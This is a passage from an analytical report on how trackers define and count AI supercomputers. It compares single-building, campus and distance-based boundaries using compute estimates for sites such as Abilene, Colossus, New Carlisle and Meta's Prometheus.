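The calculation also helps to interpret company announcements. Crusoe (2025) said each Abilene building could run up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Taken literally, that means 50,000 racks, or 3.6 million GPUs. It could also mean 50,000 GB200 modules, which have two GPUs each, or simply 50,000 GPUs. Only the last reading fits the power supply, and Epoch AI finds that it is what the industry usually means.

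### How far to trust the estimate

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites may well be larger. For Abilene, it collected six estimates of total power per building, including cooling, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

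Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, not cooling towers. The method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

The chip type is usually a guess from the owner's recent purchases, which adds further error. If Building 1 held Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the density of Amazon's Indiana site, its 103 MW would amount to about 78,000 H100e instead of 127,000.

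Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that no image shows a chip, but considers the images good enough to track construction and roughly estimate capacity. That seems right, since analysts can use them to tell a 100 MW building from a 300 MW one. They need better evidence to judge whether a building crosses a reporting threshold that is within 20% of their estimate.

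### Abilene, building by building

Epoch AI dates each increase in Abilene's capacity to particular buildings:

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | H100e on the site | One building's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | all |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | 1/2 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | 1/4 |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | 1/6 |
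| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1/8 |

Under the single-building definition, the largest AI supercomputer at Abilene has been the same size since September 2025. The whole site grew eightfold in 13 months, but a list of the largest systems would show this only as seven more entries of 127,000 H100e each.

The evidence behind these dates varies. For Buildings 5 and 6, it is Oracle's statement to investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. Epoch AI had no such statement for Buildings 7 and 8, so the last row is an estimate. Epoch AI noted that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025, and assumed that the remaining work would take about as long as it had for Building 3.

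Finished buildings can also stand idle. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, and Epoch AI had assumed that they would be running by 1 April. Later that month, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it corrected its count back to two buildings. The March picture had included a clue, since fewer cars stood beside the new buildings than beside the first two. The Federation of American Scientists regards parked vehicles as weak evidence, however, because they show only that staff are probably present.

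### Colossus, a system in one building

xAI's first Colossus comes closest to justifying the definition. The company converted a former Electrolux building in Memphis and filled it in stages. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts it at 25,000 H100e in August 2024, 100,000 three weeks later and 200,000 by February 2025, when the company reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. Building and system largely coincided. When Pilz and colleagues ranked it first in March 2025, the single-building and campus definitions would have given the same figure.

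Colossus 1 now has 276,000 H100e and 340 MW of IT power, still in a single building. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it.

Epoch AI's estimate of its capacity also fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e in September 2025, then recovered in November. Workers had removed some of the chillers while they were still installing large cooling towers. The estimate is based on how much equipment the building can cool, so the chips may have stayed in place throughout, though the operator may instead have switched off a quarter of the capacity.

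### Checking what companies announce

Buildings go up in a fixed order that is visible in satellite images: cleared land, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, then cooling and electrical equipment. A tracker can date each stage without the owner's help and use the timing of earlier buildings to predict when the next one will open.

Tracking a single building can reveal premature claims, as it did at Ajman. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company also first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

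The definition also requires no guesses about the network between buildings, but it assumes that the chips inside one building work together, which a tracker usually cannot check. Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, says it designed each building there around a single network.

### Eight buildings on one network

Crusoe has also described the whole campus that way, which counts against the definition. RCR Wireless News' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* reports the company's plan to link hundreds of thousands of GPUs in all eight buildings through one network. Oracle (2025) calls its network design Zettascale10 and offers it for clusters of up to 800,000 GPUs on campuses built within a two-kilometre radius. *OCI redefines top-level AI performance with Zettascale10 and Acceleron* (Zeichick, 2025) explains that such a cluster occupies many data centres joined by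 optical fibre, and that the first is at Abilene.

These accounts are all promotional, and none describes a training run that used all eight buildings. But connecting the buildings takes only ordinary engineering, because standard optical links cover two kilometres with almost no delay. Pilz and colleagues rejected the single-building definition because it can miss well-connected chips in several buildings on the same campus. At Abilene, it would split about 400,000 chips into eight systems, even though being in separate buildings makes little difference to training.

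Building design causes a further problem. Companies choose the size of their buildings for reasons such as construction speed, cooling and habit, and their choices differ widely. Dividing Epoch AI's site totals by the number of buildings gives these averages:

| Site | Buildings | IT power per building | H100e per building | H100e on the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (June 2026) | 2 | 473 MW | 556,000 | 1,112,000 |
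| Colossus 1 | 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 276,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 4 | 159 MW | 192,000 | 769,000 |
| Abilene | 8 | 103 MW | 127,000 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | 18 | 58 MW | 45,000 | 818,000 |

Colossus 2 ranks first by both total capacity and average capacity per building, and Epoch AI has since raised its total to 1.475 million H100e. The order of the other four almost reverses when they are ranked by average building instead of total capacity. New Carlisle has three times the capacity of Colossus 1, but its average building has a sixth of Colossus 1's capacity. If each building were a separate entry, a 100 MW cut-off would probably exclude all 18 of Amazon's buildings there, and the list would omit one of the three largest sites in the world.

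Building designs can also change within a single town. Next to the Abilene campus, Crusoe is developing two buildings for Microsoft with 336 MW of IT power each, more than three times as much as one of the first eight (Crusoe, 2026). It expects to energise the first in mid-2027. A chart of the IT power of Abilene's largest building would then jump, mainly because Crusoe had changed its building design.

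### Keeping buildings in the record

Recording each building is useful even for a tracker that uses a wider boundary. The tracker can add up the figures for individual buildings to get a total for a campus, or for everything within 10 km, but it cannot split a campus total without knowing what each building contributed.

Counting single buildings also makes mistakes easier to fix. In April 2026, Epoch AI learned that five conventional data centres and a tent-like structure at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio did not belong in its count of AI capacity. It could remove them without changing the rest of the entry, and the projected total fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

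Buildings are the main evidence for New Carlisle's timeline because the site has no cooling units to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* treats a building as operational roughly five months after its roof is complete, with allowances for unfinished equipment. By that method, seven buildings were running in June 2025. In October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 chips were in use in Indiana, which matched Epoch AI's estimate for those seven buildings.

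Epoch AI's database is a partial per-building record. It gives the number of operating buildings in 575 of its 576 dated entries, but assigns chips to a site and a date, not to a building. This hardly matters at Abilene, because the buildings are nearly identical and opened in a known order. At a site with several users, an inspector would need more information to tell whose chips are in which building.

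## What does counting a contiguous campus show and miss?

Under the campus definition, Abilene's eight buildings are one AI supercomputer with about a million H100e, and each new building makes that system larger instead of counting as a separate one. Pilz and colleagues used this definition for their dataset of about 500 systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. They counted only systems that "can support training large-scale AI models, deployed on a contiguous campus".

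### Three rejected definitions

Their objection that the single-building definition can split up well-connected chips clearly applies to Abilene. This problem probably affected few of their own entries, though, since even Colossus, the largest system at the time, was in a single building.

They rejected a fixed distance because they did not know the precise location of most of the systems. That objection is weaker now. Epoch AI, which hosts the dataset, gives a location for 406 of 482 records. Its example of a location is a street address, although some entries may well be vaguer. A tracker also needs exact positions only where one owner has two systems near each other. Satellite pictures now provide exact positions for the largest sites, and Epoch AI's newer database of AI data centres uses a rule of thumb of 10 km. The objection also applies to the campus definition, because someone who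 does not know where a system is cannot check that it is on one piece of land.

The functional definition failed because it requires data on the networks within and between systems, which public reports almost never provide. This is the strongest of the three objections, and it still holds. But Pilz and colleagues describe the chips on a campus as "linked by high-bandwidth networks", and they could not check that for most entries either, so in practice they used the campus as a proxy for the network.

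The main advantage of the campus definition is that a tracker can apply it to an ordinary press release. If a company announces 20,000 GPUs at a named data centre, the tracker can add an entry unless something suggests the chips are in several places.

### From an announcement to an entry

To be counted, a system first has to be large enough. Pilz and colleagues included a system only if its highest theoretical performance in 32-, 16- or 8-bit arithmetic was at least 1% of the leading system's on the day it started operating. Because the threshold is a share of the leader's performance, drawing a wider boundary around the leader raises the threshold for every other system. Colossus 2, counted as a whole at 1.11 million H100e, would set it at about 11,000 H100e, while the average building there would set it at half that. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) gives a fixed minimum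 of 1,000 H100e for systems after 2024, which is less than a thousandth of Colossus 2.

The "Single cluster?" field records whether an entry is confined to one campus. According to Epoch AI, "Yes" means that the source clearly implies a single system on a continuous campus with a high-bandwidth network, and that there is no evidence otherwise. The answer therefore depends on how the tracker interprets the source, possibly without having seen a map of the site. Pilz and colleagues found this judgement particularly hard for company announcements and Chinese systems. They entered "Unclear" where a system might span several campuses and "No" where it most likely did, and excluded both groups from their analysis.

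They give the number of these entries twice, and the figures differ. Their appendix on definitions counts 20 marked "Unclear" and 8 marked "No", which makes 28. Their appendix on methods says they excluded 36. Only 36 fits the rest of their arithmetic. They started with 825 entries and removed 99 that fell outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, these 36, 15 of low certainty and 113 that were only planned:

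825 − 99 − 92 − 36 − 15 − 113 = 470

The researchers analysed that number of systems, but they do not explain the difference. Overlap between the filters cannot explain it, because some of the 28 would already have been removed as duplicates, leaving fewer than 28 to remove at this step. The gap of 8 equals the number of "No" entries, so perhaps someone counted those twice. Or the two counts may come from different dates, while the researchers were still editing the data. Eight entries out of 825 would not change any trend much.

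The exclusions matter more for totals, because doubt about whether chips share a campus removes a whole system from the count, even though the chips exist either way. Pilz and colleagues recorded 30,000 NVIDIA H20 chips that the Chinese company DeepSeek probably owns, but left them out of the analysis because they were not sure that the chips were in one location. Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023 without making clear whether each was on one campus. As a result, the paper's table of coverage by company includes none of the 200,000 H100s that Amazon reportedly acquired in 2024. (The paper's summary gives Amazon's coverage as 10%, which does not match the table.) Leaving out doubtful systems makes sense for finding the largest single system, but it discards information that is useful for estimating how many chips a company or country has.

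Campuses also grow, but each entry in the dataset describes a system at one point in time. Epoch AI creates a new entry when an upgrade raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips. Two fields, "Builds Upon" and "Superseded by", link the old entry to the new one, so analysts can stop counting the old one on the date the new one starts.

### From AI supercomputers to GPU clusters

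Epoch AI has changed both its dataset's name and its claim about networks. *AI Supercomputers*, an earlier description of the dataset, defined a supercomputer as a system of many processors "that can efficiently work together". Epoch AI then renamed the dataset "GPU clusters" to reflect its broad coverage. The current documentation says that such clusters are only "sometimes configured as AI supercomputers", meaning that fast network equipment links their chips. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* adds that some owners build clusters without the network that the most demanding AI work needs.

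The two parts of the rule are no longer quite consistent, because a cluster can enter the dataset without a fast network, but a "Yes" under "Single cluster?" still requires a source that implies one. Epoch AI recommends a processed download that leaves out clusters not known to be contiguous, so in principle its users get the stricter selection. Epoch AI has since deprecated the whole dataset in favour of its AI data centres database, where it says the buildings of one entry "may or may not be networked together".

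A campus total is therefore an upper limit on what the chips can do as one system, and the real figure can be much lower. In the earlier example of a model with 10^12 parameters, two groups of chips joined by a 100 Gbit/s link would be busy only 3% of the time in synchronous training. A campus of 200,000 chips with such a link between its two halves would still be listed at 200,000, but the owner would do better to train the model on one half and use the other for something else.

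Pilz and colleagues thought it useful to include systems that had enough chips but lacked the network, because an owner can usually replace a poor network for about 10–20% of the system's total cost. That figure is plausible. Their own cost model puts the network between servers at 19% of the hardware price, so 10–20% would pay for roughly a complete new one. For Colossus, whose hardware is worth $7 billion, that is $0.7–1.4 billion. Connecting two buildings that already have good internal networks should cost less.

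The reply works well for a tracker who wants to know what a company or country could do within a year or two. It works less well for identifying which systems could have trained a particular model last spring, or could start a forbidden run next week, because the estimate covers cost but not time.

The argument also proves too much, because cost alone gives no reason to stop at the edge of the campus. If a tracker can ignore a missing network because it is cheap to add, it can ignore a missing link between two campuses for the same reason. In Epoch AI's design for 23 sites, the 4,800 km fibre ring and its switches cost $410 million, against about $240 billion for the data centres and GPUs. That is 0.17%, far below the 10–20% that Pilz and colleagues are willing to overlook. The two cases aren't identical, though, since the ring carries only gradients and each site still needs its own internal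 network.

A better reason to use the campus as the boundary is that its owner can dig a trench for fibre between two buildings without asking anyone. A link to another campus crosses other people's land, so the owner must either get permits and rights of way for the whole route or rent fibre from someone who already has them.

### Eighteen buildings at New Carlisle

The campus definition suits Amazon's site near New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) puts its area at 1,200 acres, or 4.9 square kilometres. If the land were square, each side would measure 2.2 km, within easy reach of standard optical links. The New York Times' *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* reports that Amazon's engineers developed the Trainium2 chip with Anthropic engineers and tailored it for a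 complex of this kind. This suggests that Amazon intended the buildings to work together, but it does not establish that one network connects them all.

Sherwood News described the plan as "30 huge data centers on one site". Epoch AI lists the site as one data centre, with 18 buildings in operation and 14 more to come. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a reader who compares "30 data centres" in Indiana with "one data centre" in Memphis will misjudge their relative size.

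The site also shows how the rule for upgrades behaves on a growing campus. The last column applies the 20% rule of the older GPU clusters dataset to Epoch AI's newer figures:

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | H100e | Increase | New entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW | 300,000 | | yes |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW | 471,000 | 57% | yes |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW | 686,000 | 46% | yes |
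| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 19% | no |
| March 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 | 113% | yes |

Buildings 17 and 18 add 132,000 H100e, slightly more than a building at Abilene and 132 times the minimum for a separate entry. Yet the 20% rule would exclude them because the campus they join is already very large. The links between entries also matter, because someone who added up the first three entries without removing the superseded ones would get 1,457,000 H100e, more than twice what was there in March 2026.

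A campus can also be called "fully operational" long before it is complete. According to DataCenterNews, the campus became fully operational in October 2025. By Epoch AI's count, it had seven working buildings then, and its capacity has since grown to 2.7 times that level. The next 14 buildings will probably hold Trainium3 chips, so by 2028 the entry may combine two generations of hardware. Under the campus definition, it would still count as one system, even if Amazon ran the old and new parts separately.

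A named project can also span more than one campus. New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, Amazon's collaboration with Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* says that a second campus in Canton, Mississippi, with 214,000 H100e, is likely part of the same project. Together the two would have 1,032,000 H100e, just ahead of Abilene. Someone compiling a tracker who took "Project Rainier" from a press release and entered it as one system would break the campus rule without noticing.

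### Google's buildings at Pryor

Google opened its campus near Pryor, Oklahoma, in 2011, inside the MidAmerica Industrial Park, according to Area Development's *Google Plans $600 Million Expansion at Pryor, Oklahoma, Data Center*. In an interview, *Google expands Oklahoma data centers with $9 billion investment*, Kate Franko, the company's head of data-centre public affairs, spoke of a single campus and said Google was adding two buildings to it without expanding its border.

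Epoch AI divides Pryor differently. Its entry *Google Pryor (North)* covers only two buildings, and work on the older one began in 2019, eight years after Google opened the campus. Google's earlier buildings must therefore lie outside the entry, and the word "North" implies that Epoch AI treats another part of Pryor separately. Epoch AI may have left buildings out because they are too far away or on separate land, or because they hold ordinary servers and it counts only AI chips. A tracker that copied Google's own description would have one entry for Pryor, but if it recorded only AI hardware, that entry could reasonably have the same number of chips as Epoch AI's.

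Counting the two buildings separately would hardly change the size of the largest system. Building 1 has 26,000 H100e, and Building 2, a converted warehouse, raised the total to 637,000 when it opened in September 2026. Building 2 alone therefore has 611,000 H100e, or 96% of the total, and the difference is smaller than the normal error in such estimates. The result could change much more depending on whether any other AI chips at Pryor belong to the same system. To determine that, a tracker would have to know what stands between the buildings and who owns it.

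The conversion also shows why a campus's boundary can change. A company in an industrial park can take over a neighbouring warehouse, which then becomes part of the campus even though nobody planned it. Epoch AI identified the conversion from the roof, which workers were painting white, and from the cooling towers and substation under construction to the south.

### Chinese zones that report one total

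Chinese sources create the opposite problem. Pilz and colleagues found that they sometimes report only the combined capacity of a computing zone made up of several separate campuses. This fits how China plans its computing. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) describes a national policy, formalised in 2021, that organises data centres into regional hubs, including one in Inner Mongolia. Officials who have to show progress on a hub have little reason to break down its capacity by campus.

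The Horinger New Area in Inner Mongolia is one such zone. Its authorities report 62 data-centre projects at various stages and about 150,000 petaflops of installed capacity, 146,000 of them for AI, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. China Mobile, the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China have complexes one after another along the same avenues. Nothing suggests that the three companies run their computers as one system.

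The total also comes without a number format, which Pilz and colleagues mention as another common gap in Chinese reports. The two obvious readings differ by a factor of two:

8-bit: 1.46 × 10^20 ÷ 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 74,000 H100e

16-bit: 1.46 × 10^20 ÷ 0.989 × 10^15 ≈ 148,000 H100e

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's buildings in the zone have 81,000 H100e of capacity, more than the whole zone would have if the official figure were in 8-bit. The official figure is therefore probably in 16-bit, unless it is out of date or the estimate is too high. If it is in 16-bit, Huawei would have a little over half of the zone's AI capacity, assuming that its chips, like the H100, run half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit. A tracker that counted the zone as a single AI supercomputer would then list a system nearly twice as large as Huawei's whole site.

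Outsiders would struggle to catch such a mistake in the public version of the older dataset. Epoch AI protects its sources by concealing the names of Chinese systems and rounding their figures to one significant digit. The zone would appear as 100,000 H100e and Huawei's site as 80,000, both unnamed, so a reader could not tell that one contains the other.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a November 2026 Epoch AI report by Ben Cottier, puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, or 81,000 H100e compared with 1.11 million.

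The report picks out one owner's buildings at Horinger, which the zone's own statistics do not do. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI found four buildings with dense cooling, three of them in operation, and estimated that these contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. It used the cooling equipment to estimate a power capacity of 286 MW for the four buildings, then compared this with a substation of 304 MW and backup generators of 230 MW. The substation comparison is an advantage of counting by campus, because companies often build one substation for several buildings. A tracker can therefore check the campus total even when the capacity of each building is uncertain.

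Even so, the estimate for Huawei's site depends partly on a figure for the whole zone. According to Epoch AI, about 76% of the server racks in the Horinger New Area are in use, so Epoch multiplies the capacity of Huawei's buildings by that rate. But the rate is an average over dozens of projects with different owners. If Huawei had filled all its racks, the site would have about 107,000 H100e, almost 10% of Colossus 2's capacity. Huawei may find it easier than its neighbours to fill its buildings because it makes its own chips, or it may be selling those chips elsewhere.

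It is not obvious that Huawei's site is one contiguous campus. Work began in October 2023 on three zones, West, North and South. The West and South zones have the heavy cooling that AI chips need, and the North zone does not. Epoch AI combines them in one entry, which its newer database allows, because that database does not require the land to be contiguous. If a tracker applied the stricter rule and decided that the zones were separate, the figures would be:

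| Zone | Operating AI buildings | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| West | Building 1 | 19,000 |
| South | Buildings 4 and 5 | 62,000 |
| North | none | 0 |
| All three as one site | 3 | 81,000 |

Counting only contiguous land would reduce the measured size of Huawei's largest system by almost a quarter, because two plots are separated. The difference would grow when Building 2 in the West zone opens, which Epoch AI expects in December 2026. That building would raise the site's total to 104,000 H100e.

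The same questions arise elsewhere in Inner Mongolia. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, which relays a CNN report, describes an industrial area in the city of Ulanqab where Huawei, the video platform Kuaishou and the data-centre company VNET have buildings close together. In the same city, the energy company Envision is building a campus called Galaxy with a planned IT power of 800 MW. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that it is for two unnamed internet companies. The campus definition would count Galaxy as one AI supercomputer about as large as Abilene by power. If each customer has its own network, Galaxy will contain two supercomputers, neither of them close to Abilene in power.

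### Roads, substations and neighbours

In the dictionary sense, pieces of land are "contiguous" if they touch. Epoch AI's slightly different rule is a "continuous campus without significant physical separation", which leaves the tracker to decide what is significant. Ordinary cases remain unclear under both definitions.

A public road is the simplest kind of gap in a campus. It may divide the site into two legal parcels, but 20 metres of extra fibre adds only about 0.0002 ms to a round trip. The owner needs permission to run a cable under the road, and a local authority that has approved a data centre worth billions is unlikely to refuse. Counting the two sides as separate systems makes little sense, and it would create the same loophole in a reporting threshold as counting single buildings.

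Utility-owned land should not count as a separation either. Large sites need substations, and the electricity company may own the land under them. New Carlisle is getting another substation beside Buildings 19–32, and Google's contractors built one next to Building 2 at Pryor. Under a strict rule that a campus's plots must touch, a substation between them could split one campus into two.

Plots separated by another company's land are harder to classify. Suppose Huawei had two plots at Horinger with a bank's data centre between them. A cable around the bank might be only a kilometre long, and Huawei could train a model across both plots as easily as across two buildings at Abilene. But it would need consent from the bank or the zone to lay the cable, and an outsider could not assume that it had done so. The tracker could look for other signs that the plots belong together, such as a joint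 permit, a shared substation or an announcement that describes them as one project. Without any of these, the accurate entry would be "Unclear".

Adjacent plots can also hold unrelated systems. At Abilene, Crusoe is developing two buildings for Microsoft next to the eight that OpenAI uses. If the plots share a border, a rule based only on land would combine them into a single AI supercomputer with almost 1,500 MW of IT power, well above New Carlisle, even though the chips would serve two competing companies. The campus definition therefore also needs a condition about ownership or operation.

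Satellite images help less with these questions than with counting buildings, because property lines are invisible from above and a fence may mark the area covered by a construction contract instead. Epoch AI used free satellite images, published photographs and blueprints to measure the land area of Colossus 1, Abilene and Meta's planned Hyperion site. In countries where such documents are public, a tracker can usually find out who owns the strip in between, but at Horinger it may have to guess.

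## What happens when the boundary is a fixed distance?

A fixed distance settles some cases that are hard to classify by land ownership. Two plots separated by another company's data centre count together if they are close enough. However, Pilz and colleagues lacked the exact locations needed to apply a limit of 2 or 5 miles.

Epoch AI uses a looser distance rule in its newer database. It usually groups buildings into one entry if they are less than 10 km apart and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The 10 km threshold is not a hard limit, and the buildings do not need a network between them.

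### From press releases to maps

A distance rule became practical when Epoch AI began working mainly from satellite images and permits instead of company statements. Its newer database covered only 13 large sites, all in the United States, when it launched in November 2025.

Epoch AI learned from a newspaper that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. To find their exact location, its researchers searched pictures of the county for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings there, and recognised the design from Amazon's site in Indiana. For other sites, a permit may give the street address. Once two sites are on a map, anyone can measure the distance between them.

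The ownership condition matters more as the distance limit grows. A circle of 10 km radius covers 314 square kilometres, about 90 times the area of the Abilene campus. Without that condition, a tracker would combine every AI data centre in a busy district into one supercomputer.

A soft limit suits a database that people maintain by hand, because researchers can keep an obviously single project together even if one building stands 10.5 km from the rest. But two careful people could make different lists from the same map. Epoch AI's short definition also does not specify where to measure from or how to treat several sites in a row.

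### Three sites in a row

Suppose one company has three sites in a straight line. Site A has 400,000 H100e. Site B, 8 km from A, has 300,000, and site C, 8 km beyond B, has 500,000. A and C are 16 km apart.

With a 10 km limit, A is close enough to B, and B is close enough to C. A tracker that chains neighbours together counts one system of 1.2 million H100e. A tracker that requires every pair of members to be within 10 km of each other can't put A and C in the same system. It can group A with B, for 700,000 H100e, or B with C, for 800,000.

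| Limit | Largest system if neighbours chain | Largest system if every pair must be within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 miles (3.2 km) | 500,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
| 5 miles (8.05 km) | 1,200,000 H100e | 700,000 or 800,000 H100e |
| 10 km | 1,200,000 H100e | 700,000 or 800,000 H100e |

At 2 miles, all three sites count as separate. At 5 miles (8.047 km), the results are the same as at 10 km, but the neighbouring sites are within the limit by only 47 metres.

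Chaining can produce very long systems. Ten sites at this spacing would stretch over 72 km. The linking site can also be any size, so B would join A and C even if it had only 1,000 H100e. The tracker would report a new system of 901,000 H100e on the day B opened, even though A and C already had 900,000 between them.

The tracker must also know that B exists. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, and says many sites below 100 MW could be missing. Under a chaining rule, finding one overlooked building could join known sites into the largest supercomputer on record.

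Limiting the distance between every pair avoids this, but then more than one grouping can be valid. Someone compiling a list can add a tie-break, such as forming the largest possible group first. But if a law required reports on systems above 750,000 H100e and let the owner choose the grouping, the company would pair A with B instead and have nothing to report.

A tracker could also count everything within 10 km of one chosen site. A circle of that radius around B includes all three sites, while one around A includes 700,000 H100e and one around C includes 800,000. Two sites on opposite sides of the circle can be 20 km apart, so "within a 10 km radius" is a much looser rule than "within 10 km of one another".

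### Centres, edges and cables

The 8 km between the sites also needs a definition. Suppose each site is 2 km wide along the line, the 8 km runs from centre to centre, and the cable between two sites is 30% longer than the straight line because it follows roads:

| Measured between A and B | Distance | 5-mile limit | 10 km limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest edges | 6 km | together | together |
| Centres | 8 km | together | together |
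| Farthest edges | 10 km | separate | exactly at the limit |
| Ends of the cable | 10.4 km | separate | separate |

Measuring along the cable instead of between site centres would cut the largest system under a chained 10 km rule from 1.2 million H100e to 500,000. Cable length matters to network engineers, but outsiders seldom know it. A site's centre is easy to mark on a satellite image, while finding its edges requires property records, and an owner can move those edges by buying or selling land.

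Whether distance is measured between buildings or between property edges matters more for large campuses. Meta's construction partner describes the planned Hyperion site in Louisiana as 5 miles long and 1 mile wide, and Epoch AI's own measurements agree. Buildings at opposite ends could be 5 miles (8 km) apart. A 2-mile limit between buildings could therefore split a single campus, so the fixed-distance definition does not always give a larger system than the campus definition. Measuring between property edges would keep Hyperion whole at any limit.

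### Prometheus among its neighbours

Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, is the best test of the 10 km rule because no other definition based on place fits it well. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a patchwork of weatherproof tents, rented buildings and conventional data centres along the full length of the New Albany Business Park. It had an estimated 536,000 H100e and 471 MW of IT power at the end of August 2026. The increases in Epoch AI's timeline show how much each part contributes:

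| Part of Prometheus | H100e, August 2026 | H100e, projected for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings 1–6, including one that QTS owns | 419,000 | 419,000 |
| Buildings 7–12, tents beside a gas power plant | 117,000 | 175,000 |
| Buildings 13–15, from the landlord Vantage | 0 | 219,000 |
| Buildings 16–27, tents at the northern end | 0 | 351,000 |
| Whole entry | 536,000 | 1,164,000 |

Epoch AI can combine these parts because Meta owns the chips in all of them, even where another company owns the building. If a tracker counted Vantage's property and the northern tents separately, its largest system in 2028 would have at most 594,000 H100e, about half of Epoch AI's total.

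Amazon and Microsoft have data centres in the same business park, and measuredai, in *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, places Google's cluster across the road. A definition based only on distance would count these competitors' sites as one system.

Epoch AI's rule requires no network, but Meta says it has built one. *Building the Backbone of AI* (@Scale, 2026), by two members of Meta's network team, describes trenches up to 2.7 metres wide and 6 metres deep, with room for 36 large conduits, along almost every road in the park. Each path can hold over 200,000 optical fibres. If each pair of fibres carried 800 Gbit/s, one path could give 100,000 GPUs the full network speed they would have inside a building. Meta calls the result a single training machine. Meta is promoting its own project and does not describe a training run across all the parts, but the trenches are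 far larger than ordinary office traffic would need.

The same account gives the machine's radius as 5 km in one place and 10 km in another. Parts on opposite edges would be up to 10 km apart with the smaller radius and up to 20 km apart with the larger, so only the smaller circle guarantees that every pair is within Epoch AI's usual limit. The cable lengths are better evidence. Meta pulled the cables without splices from reels of 4.9 and 7.9 km, so the two ends of a cable must be less than 8 km apart. Chaining neighbours would therefore keep directly connected parts together whether the limit is 10 km or 5 miles.

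Unlike an owner laying fibre within its own campus, Meta needed permission to dig, and the city of New Albany let it cut through a lane of traffic. The network team calls getting permission the hardest part of the job. The first site had its fibre in early 2026, little more than a year after Meta signed the main contract. Having to dig outside the campus only delayed Meta, which had money and a cooperative city.

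The tents at Prometheus come in three sets of six, and Epoch AI expects each set to start operating only when its own gas plant does. A tracker that drew boundaries around power supplies would count Prometheus as several sites, although the fibre is meant to join them into one.

The contents of a tent are uncertain too. @Scale gives 19,008 GPUs and 34 MW per tent. That would fill exactly 264 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, at a plausible 129 kW each, and equal about 48,000 H100e at roughly 2.5 H100e per GPU. Epoch AI's timeline implies about 29,000 H100e and 26 MW of IT power per tent. Over 18 tents, the difference is roughly 340,000 H100e, more than Vantage's three buildings would add. Meta's figures deserve some caution because the published article still ends with a reviewer's note that someone should approve the GPU and power numbers.

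Data Center Map, another directory, treats the same place differently, with one listing for the campus (*Meta Prometheus Campus*) and separate listings for individual buildings. The campus listing describes the data centre as located in New Albany but gives an address in Etna, another Ohio community. Measuring distances from that address could produce the wrong answer even with a precise rule.

The edge of Prometheus may also move. According to measuredai, the cluster includes capacity Meta rents elsewhere in the region, and Meta owns another 801 acres of undeveloped land in central Ohio, much of it in Johnstown. A chained limit would let the entry grow plot by plot, but with a limit on every pair, the tracker would eventually have to split it, even if Meta extended the same network.

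### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's two large Memphis sites separately, even though they have the same owner. Under its definition, only distance can justify this, so its researchers must consider the sites too far apart to count as one. A combined entry would total 1.39 million H100e, or 1.75 million with Epoch AI's later estimate for Colossus 2.

SpaceXAI does not appear to have described a training network between the two like Meta's in New Albany, and one seems less likely now that Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1. The combined figure would be a fair measure of what SpaceXAI owns around Memphis, but a poor estimate of the compute any one developer can use for a training run.

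If a third site stood between them, less than 10 km from each, a tracker that chains nearby sites together would have to list all three as one, regardless of who used them or how they were networked. Epoch AI can avoid this because it doesn't apply its distance limit strictly.

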